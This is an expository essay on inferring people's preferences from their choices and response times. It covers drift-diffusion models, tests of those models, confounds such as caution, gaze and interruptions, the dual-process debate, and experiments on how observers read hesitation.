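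Suppose her threshold is 1, and she is either indifferent ($r = 0$) or has a preference of strength 1 in one direction or the other. If we look only at her decision time and not her choice, a time of 0.2 is 1.4 times as likely under the preference, and a time of 3 is 2.9 times as likely under indifference. Even an instant answer would favour the preference by only 1.54 to 1. Slow answers can favour indifference without limit, because the factor $\exp(-r^2t/2)$ keeps shrinking as time passes. This fits the pattern that Konovalov and Krajbich found in real response times. But this inference requires knowing her threshold, because a slow answer from a very cautious person is much weaker evidence of indifference.

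If the person repeats the choice, we multiply these densities together. For a known threshold, the preference strength that makes the whole record most probable is

$$\hat r = a\,\frac{\text{sum of choices}}{\text{sum of decision times}}$$

which is the ratio from before. Machine-learning researchers have since built estimators of reward functions on it.

The formula still works when a person gives the same answer every time. If someone with $r = 4$ and $a = 1$ is asked the same question 100 times, there is a 97% chance that all the answers will be the same. If they are, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the answers alone has no finite best estimate, since a stronger preference always fits them slightly better. The ratio still gives an estimate near 4.

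### Revealing a preference without the drift-diffusion model

All of this relies on a specific account of how people decide. *Time Will Tell* uses a much weaker assumption. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer suppose that a person choosing between two options, $x$ and $y$, feels a difference in value that varies from one occasion to the next. The person chooses $x$ if the difference is positive and $y$ if it is negative, and their underlying preference is the average difference. Larger differences lead to faster decisions, but the method does not require knowing how much faster.

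Choices alone don't reveal the underlying preference unless we assume something about how the felt differences vary. If someone chooses $x$ 60% of the time, we know that the difference is positive on 60% of occasions, but not how large it is on the other 40%. The average could be negative if the differences on those occasions are much larger.

The paper's example is a choice between a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20 and a certain payment of 1. A person's attitude to risk varies, so they choose the gamble 40% of the time and the certain payment 60% of the time. The difference in utility never exceeds 0.83 when they prefer the certain payment, but it can reach 2.31 when they prefer the gamble. On average, the gamble's utility is 0.05 higher, even though they usually turn it down. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that they preferred the certain payment.

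This result depends on the scale we use to measure utility. The example sets the utility of the certain payment to 1 on every occasion. If we instead set the utility of winning 20 to 1 on every occasion, the person makes all the same choices, but the average difference becomes 0.05 in favour of the certain payment. Choices can't show which scale is right, but response times could if they depend on the felt difference in utility. On the first scale the very fastest decisions are all for the gamble, and on the second they are all for the certain payment.

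Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that the following condition is enough to reveal a preference for $x$. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing $x$, and let $F_x(t)$ and $F_y(t)$ be the proportions of $x$ choices and $y$ choices that the person makes within time $t$. Then we need

$$F_y(t) \leq \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t) \quad \text{for all } t \geq 0$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-p$ makes the condition simpler. Within any time limit, the person must have chosen $x$ at least as often as $y$. Suppose two people each choose between the film and the museum 100 times. The timing of their museum choices differs, but the timing of their film choices is the same.

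| Decided within | Film, both people | Museum, person A | Museum, person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 seconds | 45 | 25 | 35 |
| Any time | 60 | 40 | 40 |

If the same pattern holds at all times in between, person A's record reveals a preference for the film. Person B's doesn't, because the museum is ahead after one second. Person B may want the museum very much on some days and the film only slightly on most others.

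The proof relies on a person deciding faster when the felt difference between the options is larger. The decisions made within one second are therefore those with a felt difference above some size, which we don't need to know. If film choices are at least as common as museum choices within every time limit, then differences above any given size favour the film at least as often as the museum. The average difference must then favour the film or be zero.

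When the condition fails, the method yields no conclusion. In the gambling example, it would reveal no preference if the first utility scale were the right one, and a preference for the certain payment if the second were. It therefore avoids the mistake that assuming symmetry can produce.

Data from a drift-diffusion model always satisfy the condition. The model gives both options the same distribution of decision times, so $F_x$ and $F_y$ are equal and only which option the person chooses more often matters. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer show that the condition also holds if the thresholds move closer together over time, and for any model with symmetric noise. Response times are therefore most useful to someone who doubts these models, since for someone who believes in one of them, the times add only confirmation of the preference that the choices showed.

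The method replaces an assumption about noise in utility with one about timing. Random variation in response times doesn't matter as long as it is independent and doesn't systematically reverse the link between speed and value. A habit of answering quickly whenever one particular option appears could break that link.

### Comparing options that nobody has compared

If the noise is symmetric, choices already show which of two options a person prefers, but response times can also rank two options that the person has never compared, like the friend's hike and museum. Real response times vary, so we need to know which summary of them to compare. Neither the average nor the median is right in general.

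Suppose the friend picks the film over some alternative with probability $p$, which is more than half. The right summary of her response times is the time within which she makes a fraction $(1-p)/p$ of her film choices. Let $m$ be the average difference in value between the film and the alternative. She picks the alternative when the felt difference falls below zero, which happens with probability $1-p$. By symmetry, the difference rises above $2m$ equally often. Those occasions are her fastest film choices, and they make up $(1-p)/p$ of all her film choices. The slowest of them takes as long as a choice with a difference of $2m$, so a longer time means a smaller $m$.

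Suppose a person picks a film over a hike 90% of the time and over a museum 75% of the time. We take the fastest ninth of her film choices against the hike and the fastest third against the museum. If she made the choices against the hike within 0.8 seconds and those against the museum within 1.1 seconds, the museum is closer to the film in value than the hike is, so she prefers the museum to the hike.

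*Time Will Tell* also shows how to predict the exact probability that a person will choose one option over another when they have never compared the two. This requires the noise to have the same distribution for every pair, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

In a revised version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2020) applied these tools to experimental data and called the predictions remarkably accurate. The later test by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani had more mixed results.

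There is also some evidence that the usual assumptions about noise do fail. Liu and Netzer (2023) extended the approach to survey questions, such as how happy people are, where the same problem arises when comparing groups. Their online survey confirmed that response times are linked to how clear-cut an answer is. The response times supported the assumptions of standard statistical models for some common questions but not for others.

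### Measuring the value of several options

The formulas for one pair don't guarantee that a person has a consistent reward function. If the friend prefers the film to the museum with strength 1, and the museum to the hike with strength 1, then she should prefer the film to the hike with strength 2. *Measuring utility with diffusion models* (Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues, 2023) shows that drift rates come from differences in utility only if they add up in this way for every three options.

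The method starts with the log-odds of each choice, the logarithm of how many times more often the person picks one option than the other. In the drift-diffusion model this equals $2ar$. Log-odds from real data never add up exactly across comparisons, so the method adjusts them. Suppose the friend's log-odds are 2.0 for the film over the hike, 1.2 for the film over the museum and 1.1 for the museum over the hike. The last two add up to 2.3, which is an indirect estimate of the first. Berlinghieri and colleagues average the direct and indirect estimates for each pair, giving the direct one twice the weight when there are three options. The adjusted values are 2.1, 1.1 and 1.0, and now the last two add up to the first.

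The response times then supply the threshold. If $\ell$ is the adjusted log-odds for a pair, the formula for mean decision time rearranges to

$$a^2 = \mathbb{E}[T] \times \frac{\ell/2}{\tanh(\ell/2)}$$

The method averages the right-hand side over all pairs, takes the square root and divides each $\ell$ by $2a$ to get the preference strengths. With a threshold of 1 and the hike's value set to zero, the museum is worth 0.5 and the film 1.05. With a threshold of 2, both numbers halve. (Berlinghieri and colleagues set the noise to $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 1, so the numbers in their formulas look different.)

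The method was tested on data from two existing experiments in which the true value of each option was known. In one, 20 people learned by trial and error how often each of six Japanese characters won a reward, then chose between every pair eight times, and repeated this with a new set of characters. In the other, 70 people learned the values of 12 colours and chose between grids of six coloured squares, each grid worth the sum of its squares. On average, the estimated utilities rose linearly with the chance of winning in the first experiment and slightly faster than linearly with the value of the grids in the second. For many individuals the relationship was not linear, particularly in the first experiment.

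Assuming the true relationship is a straight line, the method was more accurate for individuals than a logistic regression on choices in the second experiment, though not reliably so in the first. This isn't evidence that response times helped, because the method infers the relative distances between options entirely from choices. Response times determine only the threshold, which scales all the utilities by the same factor. We need that scale to compare a cautious person with a hasty one. A more elaborate drift-diffusion method, which pools choices and times from the whole group, was about as accurate but can take hours or days to run, while this one takes microseconds.

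The method needs at least some pairs on which people don't always choose the same option, because otherwise the log-odds are infinite. Berlinghieri and colleagues tested it only on choices that had a right answer, and they describe tests on personal tastes as a next step.

Someone might prefer the film to the museum, the museum to the hike and the hike to the film. No reward function fits such preferences, and better timing data would not change that. Noise in the choices could also produce a cycle like this by accident. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* uses response times and choice frequencies to distinguish real cycles from accidental ones, and finds that a substantial proportion of the cycles in two data sets are real.

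The drift-diffusion model matched the choice rates and most of the average response times in the two experiments that Berlinghieri and colleagues analysed, but people chose between two high-value options faster than the model predicts. For those choices, the ratio formula would overestimate how strongly people preferred one option to the other, because some of their speed came from both options being good.

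## When does a slow choice mean something other than a weak preference?

A choice can be slow because the person is being careful, has a lot to read, finds the options hard to evaluate, has stopped to answer the phone or is going against a habit. In all these cases, the preference may still be strong. Researchers can control for several of these causes, but the controls work better on averages over many choices than on a single choice.

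### Caution and time pressure

In the drift-diffusion model, cautious people have higher thresholds, so they are slower on every choice. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, used choices between foods to estimate how reluctant each of 39 people was to spend more time thinking. The estimates varied widely and explained a substantial part of the differences in people's average speed. We can therefore learn little from those differences about who had strong tastes in food.

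The same person can also be slower in one setting than in another. Fudenberg and colleagues expect people to spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches, even if the gap in value is the same. People start out less sure what a house is worth to them, so they have more to gain by thinking.

Time limits have the opposite effect, but they don't make response times useless. Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, asked 102 people to make 200 choices between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money. In one block of 50 choices people had 2 seconds to answer, in another they had to look at the options for 10 seconds first, and in the remaining two they had unlimited time. People were slower on close choices both with unlimited time and with the 2-second limit. After the compulsory wait, the relationship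 was weak and could have been due to chance (p = 0.086), probably because many people had decided long before they could answer and their response times mostly measured waiting.

The simplest remedy, which Kaufmann and colleagues recommend, is to compare response times only within one person, though the conditions must also be the same. A more ambitious remedy is to estimate a separate threshold for each person, but when Konovalov and Krajbich tried this with response times alone, it failed for many of their participants.

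### Reading time and complex options

Non-decision time is hard to measure even in simple tasks. Chen and Krajbich's participants had to read only four numbers per choice. When the researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each of two groups as a whole, they estimated non-decision times of 0.27 and 0.43 seconds, but when they fitted it to each person separately, the averages for the same groups were 0.74 and 0.69 seconds. The estimates will probably be far more uncertain when participants have to read two long paragraphs of text.

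Starting the clock only after people have read the options wouldn't solve the problem, because they begin to decide while they read. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest text complexity as another way to group comparisons.

Complexity can also slow the decision itself, and it slows some people more than others. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* reports that people with higher intelligence scores were faster only on simple tests and took longer to reach correct solutions on hard problems. Those problems had right answers, unlike choices based on preference, but the result suggests that each annotator needs more than a single speed correction, because someone who is quick on easy comparisons may be slow on hard ones. Grouping responses by both annotator and complexity would help, but it would leave fewer responses in each group.

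### Where people look

The drift-diffusion model described so far takes no account of where the person is looking. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Drift Diffusion Model* credits work by Krajbich and colleagues in 2010 with bringing in eye movements. In gaze-dependent versions, an option counts for less while the person is looking at the other one. If the options are worth $v_1$ and $v_2$, the drift rate is

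$$v_1 - \theta v_2 \ \text{ while looking at the first}, \qquad \theta v_1 - v_2 \ \text{ while looking at the second}$$

where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\theta = 1$ gaze has no effect.

Suppose the film and the museum are each worth 4 to the friend and $\theta = 0.5$. The drift is 2 towards the film while she looks at the film listings and 2 towards the museum while she looks at its leaflet. If she divides her time equally, the two drifts cancel out. If she spends 70% of it on the film listings, the average drift is 0.8 towards the film, and an analyst who didn't track her eyes would infer a preference that she doesn't have. Attention could also slow down someone who does prefer the film, if they kept looking at the leaflet.

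If both options were worth only 1, the drift would swing between 0.5 in one direction and 0.5 in the other. With larger swings, the evidence reaches a threshold sooner. This may be why, in the data Berlinghieri and colleagues analysed, people chose between two good options faster than the standard model predicts.

Gaze need not matter in this way for an ideal decision-maker. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that someone who is equally unsure about both options learns fastest by always dividing attention equally between them, and their model then makes the same predictions as one without attention. Experimenters can use an eye tracker to measure how far real people depart from this ideal. Without one, they can at least show each pair in both positions, so that a habit of looking left first averages out.

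### Practice, fatigue and interruptions

Chabris and colleagues found that people sped up steadily over just 27 questions. If the close choices happen to come first, practice will exaggerate the link between slowness and weak preference, and if they come last, practice will hide that link. The effect of tiredness is harder to predict, because a tired person might think more slowly or might settle for less evidence. Chen and Krajbich randomised the order of the choices within each block and varied whether the rushed or the delayed block came first. This protects averages, but a single response can still reflect how fresh or tired the person was. Grouping responses by labelling session, which Kaufmann and colleagues also mention, would remove slow changes between sessions.

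Interruptions are a particular worry in online studies, where nobody can see what participants are doing. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* recruited 1,501 people through Prolific, and about 95% of them passed an attention check. This suggests that most of them read the questions, but the check can't detect someone who stops to make a cup of tea and then answers carefully. A time limit would detect such a break, but it also makes people less cautious, and 22% of the participants under time pressure missed at least one of their 14 deadlines.

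Even rare interruptions can make a very long pause weak evidence of indifference. In the earlier example, where the friend has a threshold of 1 and is either indifferent or has a preference of strength 1, a decision time of 3 favoured indifference by 2.9 to 1, and a time of 6 would favour it by 13 to 1. Suppose that 5% of responses include an interruption, which makes any total time between 0 and 10 equally likely. The ratios then fall to 2.4 to 1 and 1.2 to 1. A time of 3 is still informative, but a time of 6 is now more likely to come from an interruption than from a hard decision.

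A common remedy is to discard the slowest responses, as Chabris and colleagues did with the slowest 2%. But Konovalov and Krajbich got their best estimates of preferences from the slowest tenth of responses. Two of their three tasks had time limits, which ruled out long interruptions. Their method might do much worse with response times collected online.

### Are fast choices intuitive?

Some psychologists and economists interpret response times differently. According to dual-process theory, people have a fast, automatic way of deciding and a slow, deliberate one. If so, a fast choice might show what someone does by intuition, and a slow choice what they do after reflection. Ariel Rubinstein interpreted response times this way in 2007, as did David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak in an influential 2012 study of cooperation.

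Rand and colleagues put people in groups of four and gave each person 40 units of money to keep or contribute. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally, so each unit contributed returned half a unit to every member. People who decided faster contributed more, which suggested that people cooperate by intuition and act selfishly after deliberating.

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, argue that preference strength alone can produce such patterns. If an experimenter offers people good ales and cheap bourbons, most people will choose an ale quickly, and the few who choose a bourbon will do so slowly because the choice is close for them. Ale then seems to be the intuitive choice, but an experimenter who offered good bourbons and cheap ales would conclude that bourbon is.

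In one of Krajbich and colleagues' data sets, 25 people made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous division of money. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. But people chose selfishly 64% of the time, so the selfish option tended to be more attractive in the choices they were given. Once the researchers controlled for preference strength, the two kinds of choice took equally long.

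The researchers could also create a difference in response times by selecting questions. When 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger payment later, impatient and patient choices took about the same time. After the researchers removed 76 of the 216 questions, leaving those on which the immediate payment was more attractive, impatient choices were reliably faster, even though nobody's thinking had changed.

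In one direct test, researchers repeated the cooperation experiment with 175 people and three different returns on contributions. If cooperation is intuitive, the faster half of people should contribute more than the slower half in all three versions. If response times instead reflect strength of preference, the faster half should contribute more only when contributing is the more attractive option.

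| Return to each member per unit | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The difference in the middle row could be chance, but the other two differences are reliable and go in opposite directions, as the preference-strength account predicts. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, also cautions that the faster of two choices may still be slow enough to involve deliberation, and the "fast" selfish choices above took nearly three seconds.

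This is a strong case against calling a choice intuitive because it was fast. *Rethinking fast and slow*, a commentary by Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), points out that this case doesn't refute dual-process theory. Many dual-process theorists also reject the inference from speed to intuition. They hold that people start to deliberate when they notice a conflict between two possible answers.

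Pennycook and colleagues' main evidence comes from puzzles about probability. In one, Paul belongs to a group that is 99.5% nurses, but his description sounds like a doctor's. Most people say he is a doctor, but they take about five seconds longer than when the description and the group agree. A single process could explain this, since conflicting evidence makes the decision close, and close decisions are slow. But when the group is only 70% nurses, the slowdown shrinks for people who say "doctor" and not for people who say "nurse". Pennycook and colleagues explain that those who say "nurse" spend their time overriding the stereotype, which is equally strong in both versions, while some of those who say "doctor" never notice the conflict. A simple drift-diffusion model has no obvious way to produce this asymmetry. Still, it is unclear how often people override an intuition when choosing what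 they like, rather than judging probability.

Even on reasoning problems, a slow answer is a poor sign of reflection. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) timed 391 people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Response times were only weakly correlated with accuracy.

The dispute matters for inferring preferences because a person with two systems may not have a single reward function. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* models a dieter whose automatic system values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while the deliberate system values them at −1 and 1. Overriding the automatic system carries a penalty, and if the penalty is large enough, the dieter eats the doughnut. As in the doughnut example from Evans and colleagues, an observer who assumes the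 dieter is rational can then infer the wrong goals and make recommendations that leave the dieter worse off. The model doesn't include response times, but if it is right about people, a slow choice of kale could reflect the effort of resisting the doughnut rather than doubt about which is better.

### Leaning one way before thinking starts

Putting people under time pressure tests intuition better than comparing fast and slow choices, because the experimenter controls the speed. Hurrying people should make them more generous if everyone's intuition favours cooperation, and less generous if everyone's intuition is selfish. *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* found that cutting the average response time from 3.7 to 0.9 seconds reduced the share of generous choices from 41% to 37%, but neither of two replications found this effect.

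In the simple drift-diffusion model, time pressure lowers the threshold, so choices become less consistent and everyone should move towards 50%. Chen and Krajbich instead found that time pressure made generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish.

They explain this by letting the evidence start closer to one threshold, as it might for someone who usually chooses the same kind of option. Suppose the friend prefers the film to the museum with a strength of 0.25. With no head start, she picks the film 62% of the time at a threshold of 1 and 56% of the time at a threshold of 0.5. If the evidence starts 0.25 units towards the film, she picks it 74% of the time at the higher threshold and 79% at the lower one. Under pressure she has less time to move away from her initial leaning, so it affects her choice more.

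To test this, the two researchers estimated starting points only from the choices people made without time limits. People whose starting point favoured generosity tended to be more generous under time pressure than after the compulsory delay (rank correlation 0.46). The model with a starting point also fitted 71 of the 102 people better than the one without, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. It had a smaller advantage over a standard choice model in predicting new choices, and its predictions were slightly worse for people who leaned towards selfishness.

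A model with a biased starting point combines parts of both theories. It has a single process of weighing evidence, but that process begins with a leaning that one could reasonably call an intuition. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026) interprets the starting point this way in a study of the prisoner's dilemma.

Ignoring such a leaning biases the estimate of preference strength. Suppose an indifferent person has a threshold of 1 and a head start of 0.25 towards the film. By the gambling argument, their average choice is 0.25 and their mean decision time is $1 - 0.25^2 = 0.94$. Dividing the first by the second gives an estimated preference strength of 0.27, although the person has no preference. They are also slower when they choose the museum, because the evidence starts further from that threshold, so a slow choice can mean that someone has gone against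 their habit.

### Testing the drift-diffusion model

All these corrections assume that some version of the drift-diffusion model is right. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the drift-diffusion model*, work out what data would prove it wrong. They allow the threshold to change over time in any way, so that it becomes a function $a(t)$. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that a person who decides at time $t$ chooses the first option. If the model is right, then

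$$a(t) = \frac{1}{2r} \ln \frac{p(t)}{1 - p(t)}$$

For example, if the friend picks the film 80% of the time when she answers after one second and 60% of the time when she answers after three, her threshold must have fallen by about 70% between those times. The average choice imbalance and the average decision time determine $r$. The threshold and $r$ then determine the full distribution of decision times, which the analyst can compare with the observed one. With several pairs of options, the analyst can also check that the threshold is the same for every pair and that the preference strengths add up across pairs.

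The test needs a great deal of data. Fudenberg and colleagues tried it on simulated records of 1,000 choices between the same two options. One set came from a rival model, in which a person is equally likely to decide at any moment, however long they have been thinking. A version of the test that allowed only simple changes in the threshold correctly rejected the drift-diffusion model 98% of the time. A more flexible version rejected it only 28% of the time. No one can consider the same question afresh 1,000 times, so passing this test on a realistic amount of data would be weak support for the model.

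Non-decision time makes testing harder still. The method can handle a constant delay, but the four economists suspect that if the delay varies randomly, no amount of data will separate it from the decision time without further assumptions about the threshold. Reading time that varies randomly would be one such delay.

In *Testing the DDM*, Bucher and Glimcher (2020) use an experiment designed to show evidence accumulating by measuring how accuracy changes over time.

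### Stopping while still learning what you like

With a constant threshold, slow answers to any one question are as accurate as fast ones, but in many experiments the slow answers are less accurate. The 2018 paper by Fudenberg and colleagues explains why a sensible person's answers might follow this pattern.

In their model, the friend doesn't know exactly how much she would enjoy the film or the museum. Thinking gives her noisy information about both, at a constant cost per unit of time, and she stops when more thought is no longer worth the cost. Suppose the evidence is still balanced after a long time. If she knew that one option was much better, she would put the balance down to bad luck and keep thinking. Because she doesn't know this, she concludes that the two are about equally good and picks one. For long decisions, her threshold is approximately

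$$a(t) \approx \frac{1}{2c\,(1/\sigma_0^2 + t/\alpha^2)}$$

where $c$ is the cost of time, $\sigma_0$ is how unsure she was at the start and $\alpha$ is the size of the noise. If $\sigma_0$ and $\alpha$ are both 1, the threshold halves between $t = 3$ and $t = 7$.

Slow choices are then less accurate because they occur more often on hard questions and because the person makes them with weaker evidence for the chosen option. Thinking for longer provides more information, but Fudenberg and colleagues prove that these two effects always outweigh that benefit on average if the person has correct expectations about the range of questions.

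One test of the idea used data from 39 hungry people who rated 70 foods and then made 100 choices between pairs of them. A falling threshold fitted significantly better than a constant one for 36 people. The direct evidence was weaker, since only 12 people were significantly faster when their choices agreed with their ratings, though none were significantly slower. The analysis also treats the ratings as exact measures of value. In a later experiment by Rahul Bhui, people judged which way most of the dots on a screen were moving, so the right answers were known. Faster answers were again more accurate, and a falling threshold again fitted better.

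Fudenberg and colleagues show that almost any stopping threshold is optimal for some cost of time, if that cost can change as the person thinks. But people sometimes think for too long. Gates and colleagues describe experiments with a fixed total time in which people spent too much of it on close choices with little at stake, and earned more when the experimenters cut them off.

If the threshold falls over time, the friend's long pause suggests both that she likes the film and the museum almost equally and that her choice of the film is a less reliable guide to which she prefers. In Konovalov and Krajbich's data, slow choices agreed less with estimated preferences, but this doesn't settle whether the threshold falls. The questions varied in difficulty, and mixing easy and hard questions makes slow choices less accurate even if the threshold stays fixed.

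### When is a pause interpretable?

A pause is easiest to interpret when we can compare it with the same person's response to a similar question under the same conditions. The friend's two answers come close to allowing that comparison. Both questions were short, came one after the other and concerned how to spend the same afternoon, so she was probably about as cautious with each and needed about as long to understand it. The film was an option both times, so a habit of saying yes to films would have sped up both answers and can't easily explain why one was slower.

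The comparison would fail if something affected only the second question. She might have been distracted, or have had a more complicated idea of what a museum visit would involve. Asking her again later would help with the distraction, which is unlikely to recur at the same point, but a museum visit that is hard to imagine would slow her down every time. We could distinguish this from a close preference by checking whether she sometimes chooses the museum. If she always picks the film, however long she takes, she probably finds the museum much less attractive and is slow because it is hard to imagine.

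## How does a Bayesian observer infer preferences from a choice and its timing?

A Bayesian observer infers preferences by applying Bayes' rule to a choice and its timing together. Gates and colleagues built such an observer from the drift-diffusion model and found that ordinary people watching someone hesitate drew broadly similar conclusions. Their experiments could not test whether such conclusions are correct.

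### Running the drift-diffusion model backwards

Suppose someone chooses between A and B while an observer watches. The observer doesn't know the utilities $u_A$ and $u_B$, so it gives each the same prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difference $d = u_A - u_B$ then has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 2. The observer assumes that evidence drifts towards A at rate $r = kd$, where $k$ is how strongly a difference in utility affects the person's thinking. It also assumes that the person stops at threshold $a$. For simplicity, the model leaves out non-decision time.

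If the person picks A after time $t$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(d \mid Y = +1, T = t) \propto p(d)\; p(Y = +1, T = t \mid r = kd,\, a)$$

The last factor is the joint density of choice and time that we used for a single decision. Gates and colleagues calculate the posterior numerically, but here it also has a simple form. The density depends on $d$ only through $\exp(akd - k^2d^2t/2)$, and multiplying this by a normal prior gives another normal distribution. Its mean is

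$$\mathbb{E}[d \mid Y = +1, T = t] = \frac{ak}{k^2 t + \tfrac{1}{2}}$$

and its variance is 1 divided by the same denominator. The $\tfrac{1}{2}$ comes from the prior. Without it, an instant choice would imply an infinitely strong preference.

Gates and colleagues chose $a = 2.08$ and $k = 0.42$ because these values best matched participants' answers in their first two experiments. The values describe what participants seemed to assume about the person they watched, and they are not measurements of a real decision-maker. With these values and the noise set to 1, the Bayesian observer reaches the following conclusions.

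| Time taken to choose A | Average inferred difference | Standard deviation | Probability that A is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 0 | 1.41 | 50% |
| 3 seconds | 0.85 | 0.99 | 81% |
| 5 seconds | 0.63 | 0.85 | 77% |
| 7 seconds | 0.50 | 0.76 | 75% |
| 9 seconds | 0.42 | 0.69 | 73% |

The inferred difference halves as the response time rises from 3 to 9 seconds. The observer also becomes slightly less sure that the person prefers A, because a slow choice suggests a near tie, which noise could easily have decided. Even after a quick choice, the standard deviation is larger than the estimate.

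### Why hesitating over C counts in C's favour

Suppose the person picks A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9 seconds, as the friend did with the film (A), the hike (B) and the museum (C).

A is probably the best of the three, and the slow choice suggests that C is closer in value to A than B is. The model estimates all three utilities together. Their averages start at 0, and after the two choices they are 0.46 for A, −0.05 for C and −0.41 for B.

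The conclusion is weak. C is worth more than B with a probability of about 63%, and because choices are noisy, the chance that the person would pick C over B is only about 60%. If both choices had taken equally long, the chance of picking C would have been 50%.

The same two response times lead to the opposite conclusion if the person rejects A on both occasions. Picking B over A quickly and C over A slowly suggests that B is far better than A and C only slightly better, so the person probably prefers B to C.

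All this depends on the prior being the same for every option. An observer who already knew that the friend finds museums dull would start with a lower average for C, and the friend's long pause might not be enough to raise it above the average for B.

### Do people draw these conclusions?

In their first experiment, Gates and colleagues showed people eight short videos. In each one, a person uncovered two labelled bowls, looked from one to the other, and reached into one 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds after the video began. Viewers then moved a slider to show which item they thought the person preferred, and how strongly. The researchers recruited 481 viewers and excluded 66 who had said more than once that the person preferred the item left behind.

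The remaining 415 inferred weaker preferences from slower choices. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 50 (a strong preference for the chosen item), their ratings fell by 2.87 points for every extra second. The fitted line runs from about 36 points at 3 seconds to 19 at 9 seconds, so the inferred preference roughly halves, as it does in the model. Forty people (9.6%) ignored timing and gave the chosen item the maximum rating every time.

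The experiment made timing easy to notice. Viewers saw the same person and the same bowls eight times, and little changed except which bowl the person picked and how long the choice took. A viewer with no firm belief about what hesitation means could have guessed that the pauses were supposed to matter.

In the second, harder experiment, a new group of 478 people watched pairs of videos, one with a 3-second choice between A and B and one with a 9-second choice between A and C. They then used a slider to predict what the person would choose if offered B or C, with 50 meaning that both were equally likely. The table shows how far the average prediction moved from 50 towards the option the model favours, alongside the model's result for the fitted values.

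| What viewers saw | Model favours | Viewers' prediction | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B quickly, A over C slowly | C | 8.0 | about 10 |
| B over A quickly, C over A slowly | B | 14.5 | about 10 |
| B over A quickly, A over C slowly | B | 25.2 | about 25 |
| A over B quickly, C over A slowly | C | 22.3 | about 25 |

In the last two rows viewers didn't need the timing, because someone who prefers B to A and A to C should prefer B to C. In the first two rows only the timing distinguishes B from C, and viewers still did better than chance, though they were about half as confident. Gates and colleagues had fitted the model to these answers, so the close match in size is not an independent test. They also note that the model's predictions for this experiment vary a lot with the parameters. The better evidence is that timing shifted viewers' answers in the right direction, and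 by less than choices did.

The model can't explain why people did so much better in the second row than in the first. Gates and colleagues suggest that it feels easier to compare two items when the person has chosen both. Viewers may also have used a simpler rule, that a quick choice means a strong preference. That rule is enough to get the second row right, because the person chose B quickly. To get the first row right, viewers must also see that hesitating before *rejecting* C counts in C's favour. The friend's choices are like those in the first row, and viewers gave the equivalent of the museum only a 58% chance of being preferred to the equivalent of the hike.

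Gates and colleagues contrast their task with an earlier experiment on young children. The children watched a puppet consistently choose one object over a second, and choose a third object over the second only some of the time. They could work out which object the puppet liked best from how often it made each choice. The adults in the second experiment saw each choice only once, so they needed its speed to do the same.

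A rival model, the linear ballistic accumulator, fitted both experiments equally well, so these results don't show that people have anything like a drift-diffusion model in mind. In the rival model, the evidence for each option rises in a straight line, and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen. The two models' predictions differ for choices made in under 3 seconds, but the experiments didn't include any choices that fast. Testing them could also show whether people discount almost instant answers, which may reflect only an initial leaning.

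### Cautious and careless choosers

A quick choice suggests a stronger preference if it comes from someone who usually thinks carefully. The inferred difference is proportional to the threshold $a$, so if the observer believes that a person requires twice as much evidence before choosing, the observer infers a preference twice as strong from the same response time.

Gates and colleagues tested this in three further experiments, each with about 480 people. They described the decision-maker as either cautious or careless and then showed a quick or a slow choice. Experiment 3 reused the videos of the bowls, with a few lines of text above them. Experiment 4A showed a text exchange in which a friend called Alice mentioned the decision-maker's day at work and asked "A or B?", and the decision-maker answered after 2 or 8.9 seconds. Experiment 4B used a short written story in which the person answered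 either immediately or "after awhile".

The researchers also checked whether participants had taken in the description, by asking after each choice whether the person felt "meticulous and cautious" or "careless and inattentive". Because the rating scales differed, the table shows the effects as percentages of the scale. It also shows, for each kind of description, the share of participants who answered at least three of the four checks correctly.

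| | Experiment 3 (videos) | Experiment 4A (messages) | Experiment 4B (stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick choice rather than slow | +4.1 | +21.0 | +9.6 |
| Cautious person rather than careless | +11.5 | +5.0 | +18.1 |
| Extra effect of speed for a cautious person | +2.6 | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| Passed checks, cautious description | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Passed checks, careless description | 54% | 25% | 79% |

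In all three experiments, participants inferred stronger preferences from quick choices than from slow ones, and from cautious people's choices than from careless people's. The model predicts that speed should matter more when the person is cautious, but this effect (third row) was statistically significant only in Experiment 4A, and only just (p = 0.04).

I don't think this counts against the model. If caution multiplies the inferred preference, the extra effect should equal the product of the first two effects divided by the average rating. The predicted values are 0.8, 2.2 and 3.1 percentage points, each within the margin of error of the measured effect. The experiments were too small to detect effects of this size reliably. Gates and colleagues had expected a far larger effect because a pilot study of 13 people found one of 28.5 points.

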